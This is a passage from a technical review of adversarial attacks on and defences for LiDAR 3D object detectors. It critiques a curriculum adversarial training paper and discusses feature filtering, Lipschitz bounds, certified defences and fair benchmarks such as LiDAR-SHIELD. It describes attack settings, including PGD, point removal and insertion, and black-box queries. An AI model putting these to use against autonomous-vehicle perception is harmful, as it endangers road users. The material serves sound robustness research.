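*Curriculum-Guided Adversarial Learning for Enhanced Robustness in 3D Object Detection*, published in the journal *Sensors* in March 2025, combines adversarial training with a change to the network. It adds a "nonlinear enhancement block" to PointPillars, between the 2D network and the detection head. The block consists of three radial basis function networks, whose units compare their input x with a stored centre c. A standard Gaussian unit outputs

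$$z=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero with distance. The width σ sets how fast it falls.

Training has three stages. First, PointPillars learns from scans sorted from easy to hard, while the block stays fixed. Then the whole network trains on clean and attacked scans together. Finally, the block alone trains on attacked scans. The researchers also pasted simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists into the training scans.

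The table gives mAP for three perturbation limits, presumably in centimetres.

| Version | Limit 1 | Limit 5 | Limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 62.1 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| with the block | 72.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| with the block and adversarial curriculum | 73.5 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| with the block, added objects and sorted scans | 91.7 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| with everything | 91.8 | 90.6 | 89.0 |

Nearly all the apparent robustness comes from the block. Adversarial training adds only 0.2 points at the largest limit, or 2.1 points when the training data include the pasted objects. The paper therefore describes the modified detector as inherently robust.

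The experiments didn't test that claim against an attacker who adapts to the design. The attack takes gradients from two other networks, PointNet and Cylinder3D, and the paper describes this as simulating a black-box attack. The paper also acknowledges studying only attacks based on the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step using only the sign of each gradient entry.

The block's design suggests that it may mask gradients. A Gaussian unit's slope five widths (5σ) from its centre is about 1/30,000 of its maximum, so backpropagation through the block may give an attacker almost no gradient. Adding the block to the front of PointRCNN raised its mAP at a perturbation limit of 5 from 18.5 to 69.8 without adversarial training. An adaptive attacker could keep the real block in the forward pass, compute gradients with a larger σ, and take many steps. The claim of robustness would be much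 stronger if accuracy stayed high under that attack.

The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Training with the pasted objects raised PV-RCNN's AP for pedestrians from 67 to 91, an unusually large gain from extra data. The paper describes the robustness tests as using perturbed training scans in one passage and evaluation scans in another. High scores would be unsurprising if the tests used training scans.

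The description of the block can't be quite right either. With the stated layer sizes, the first of its three networks would need to store about 8.6 billion numbers, or 34 GB, but the experiments used graphics cards with 24 GB of memory.

### Training and filtering at the voxel features

A defence against direct feature attacks could use adversarial training after the encoder. With E as the encoder and G as the rest of the detector, the inner problem becomes

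$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(G(E(X)+\delta),Y\big).$$

Training a detector on perturbed voxel features avoids the misleading gradients at the voxel grid. The idea is promising because training V2VNet on perturbed feature maps almost eliminated the damage from one malicious vehicle. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abraha and colleagues report testing it on a single vehicle's voxel features.

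Abraha and colleagues' added network could supply the perturbations in at most 2 milliseconds per scan, but it would have to keep training alongside the detector. Otherwise, the detector could learn to undo one fixed rule and remain vulnerable to others. Even a successful defence of this kind wouldn't cover every attack, because moving points can empty or fill voxels, which perturbing existing features can't do.

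Another option is a denoising layer, which replaces each feature with a weighted average of similar features nearby. Averaging k neighbouring features shrinks the typical error by a factor of √k if their errors are independent, but adversarial errors needn't be. Abraha and colleagues' network gives voxels with similar positions and intensities nearly the same shift, and averaging leaves a shared shift unchanged. With a mean encoder, averaging neighbouring features would also blur the positions that the detector needs.

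A simpler filter would suit the mean encoder. The average position of a voxel's points must lie inside the voxel, so the software could move any position outside it to the nearest point on its boundary. This would undo part of the largest perturbations on KITTI, but it would not stop an attack that kept the positions inside their voxels.

### Limiting how sensitive the layers are

The Lipschitz constant measures how much a function can amplify a change. It is the smallest L for which

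$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

holds for all inputs x and y. For a linear layer, L is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch any input. ReLU, max pooling and softmax have constants of at most 1. If training kept L small for the whole network after the encoder, small feature changes could have only small effects.

In the earlier example, an attacker had to lower the sum used to compute a car's score by 3.93 to hide the car. If that sum has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the features, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 3.93/L can hide it.

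The difficulty is finding a useful value of L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound, but Abraha and colleagues warn that it can be very pessimistic, even when the constant for each layer is exact. Two small layers show why:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two layers can each stretch an input tenfold, so the product bound is 100. But the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

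The error in a Lipschitz bound compounds with depth. Ten layers with Lipschitz constants of 2 give a bound of 1,024, which guarantees safety only for perturbations with a norm below 0.004. Shifting 20,000 voxel features by 1 centimetre each produces a perturbation with a norm of 1.4. Forcing every layer to have a small constant would tighten the bound, but could also stop the detector from responding to small, real differences between objects.

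A bound on the later layers does not extend back to the points. If a point moves 2 millimetres, from 10.049 to 10.051 metres, it can enter an empty voxel and change that voxel's first entry from 0 to 10.051. The entry then changes by about 5,000 times the distance the point moved, and halving that distance doubles the ratio. Voxelization therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the bound covers only attacks that leave the set of occupied voxels unchanged.

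### Certified guarantees

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit, known or unknown, can change the output. Certification methods for point clouds mostly cover classification, in which a network gives one label to a single object.

Randomized smoothing, which *PointCert* (2023) uses as a baseline, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the point cloud and takes a majority vote on their labels. The vote can't change if the ℓ2 norm of the entire perturbation is below a certified radius γ. If an attacker can move each point by at most η, this guarantee covers up to γ²/η² moved points.

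With noise of 5 centimetres and 99.9% of the votes for one label, the guaranteed radius is about 15 centimetres. If each point can move 5 centimetres, the guarantee covers only nine of the 120,000 points in a driving scan.

*PointGuard* (2021) also covers added and deleted points. It classifies many small random subsets of the cloud and takes a majority vote. If the cloud has 1,024 points, each subset has 16, and an attacker modifies 10 points, about 85% of the subsets contain none of the modified points. The attack can therefore change at most about 15% of the votes, which is too few to overturn an 80% to 20% lead.

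This works for classifiers because they can often recognise an object from a few points, but a detector needs thousands to find all the cars in a scene. If each subset contained half the scan and an attacker modified 10 points, only about one subset in a thousand would contain none of them. An attack that moves every point slightly would leave no clean subset. The detector would also have to combine votes about whole lists of boxes instead of single labels.

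*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) presents 3DCertify, a verifier that covers rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering. These transform the whole cloud according to a few parameters, whereas PGD can move each point separately. None of these three methods certifies a voxel-based detector.

### What a fair test requires

A defence needs to be tested against attacks that use its own gradients and attacks that don't. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, whose code is public, makes it easier to run both. The detector stays in its own software environment and, on request, returns its settings, its output on a scan, or the gradient with respect to the input. The same attack code can therefore test many detectors.

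The white-box tests include 40-step PGD, removing up to 1.5% of the points in ten rounds, and adding 300 points near sensitive locations. The table gives mAP ratios for undefended detectors as percentages.

| Attack | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| points shifted up to 5 cm | 90.9 | 33.0 | 89.1 | 22.8 |
| points shifted up to 10 cm | 65.5 | 10.6 | 73.2 | 3.5 |
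| 1.5% of points removed | 68.0 | 57.4 | 85.3 | 80.0 |
| 300 points added, moved up to 0.5 m | 65.3 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 93.9 |

The KITTI results closely match those of Zhang and colleagues, who used the same PGD settings. *LiDAR-SHIELD* doesn't mention reversing the gradient for SECOND, but its figure of 65.5% is much closer to Zhang and colleagues' result with the gradient reversed (70.8%) than to their result with the ordinary attack (93.8%). A fair test should report the gradient direction and try both, since the choice can determine whether a voxel-based detector looks robust.

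The black-box test, LiDAttack, adds 20 points near each target and refines them with up to 1,000 queries. The attack lowered SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5, a relative loss of 25%. LiDAttack had barely affected the four detectors that Chandorkar and colleagues tested, but its effect on SECOND is a further reason to doubt that such detectors resist black-box attacks.

Defences that mask the detector's gradients, such as rounding coordinates, should especially be tested against attacks that don't use those gradients, such as LiDAttack and points crafted on other networks. Accuracy under attack should also never be clearly higher than accuracy on clean scans, but it was for SECOND after adversarial training.

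Measured robustness also depends on how researchers count successful attacks. Chandorkar and colleagues count only objects that the detector found in the clean scan, which excludes existing misses. Results for a defended detector should also include its accuracy on clean scans, because a detector that already misses many pedestrians has fewer detections for an attack to remove.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* has so far reported results only for undefended detectors, and all its attacks on detection alter the point cloud. To test a defence of voxel features, it would also need to return gradients with respect to those features and accept perturbed features as input.
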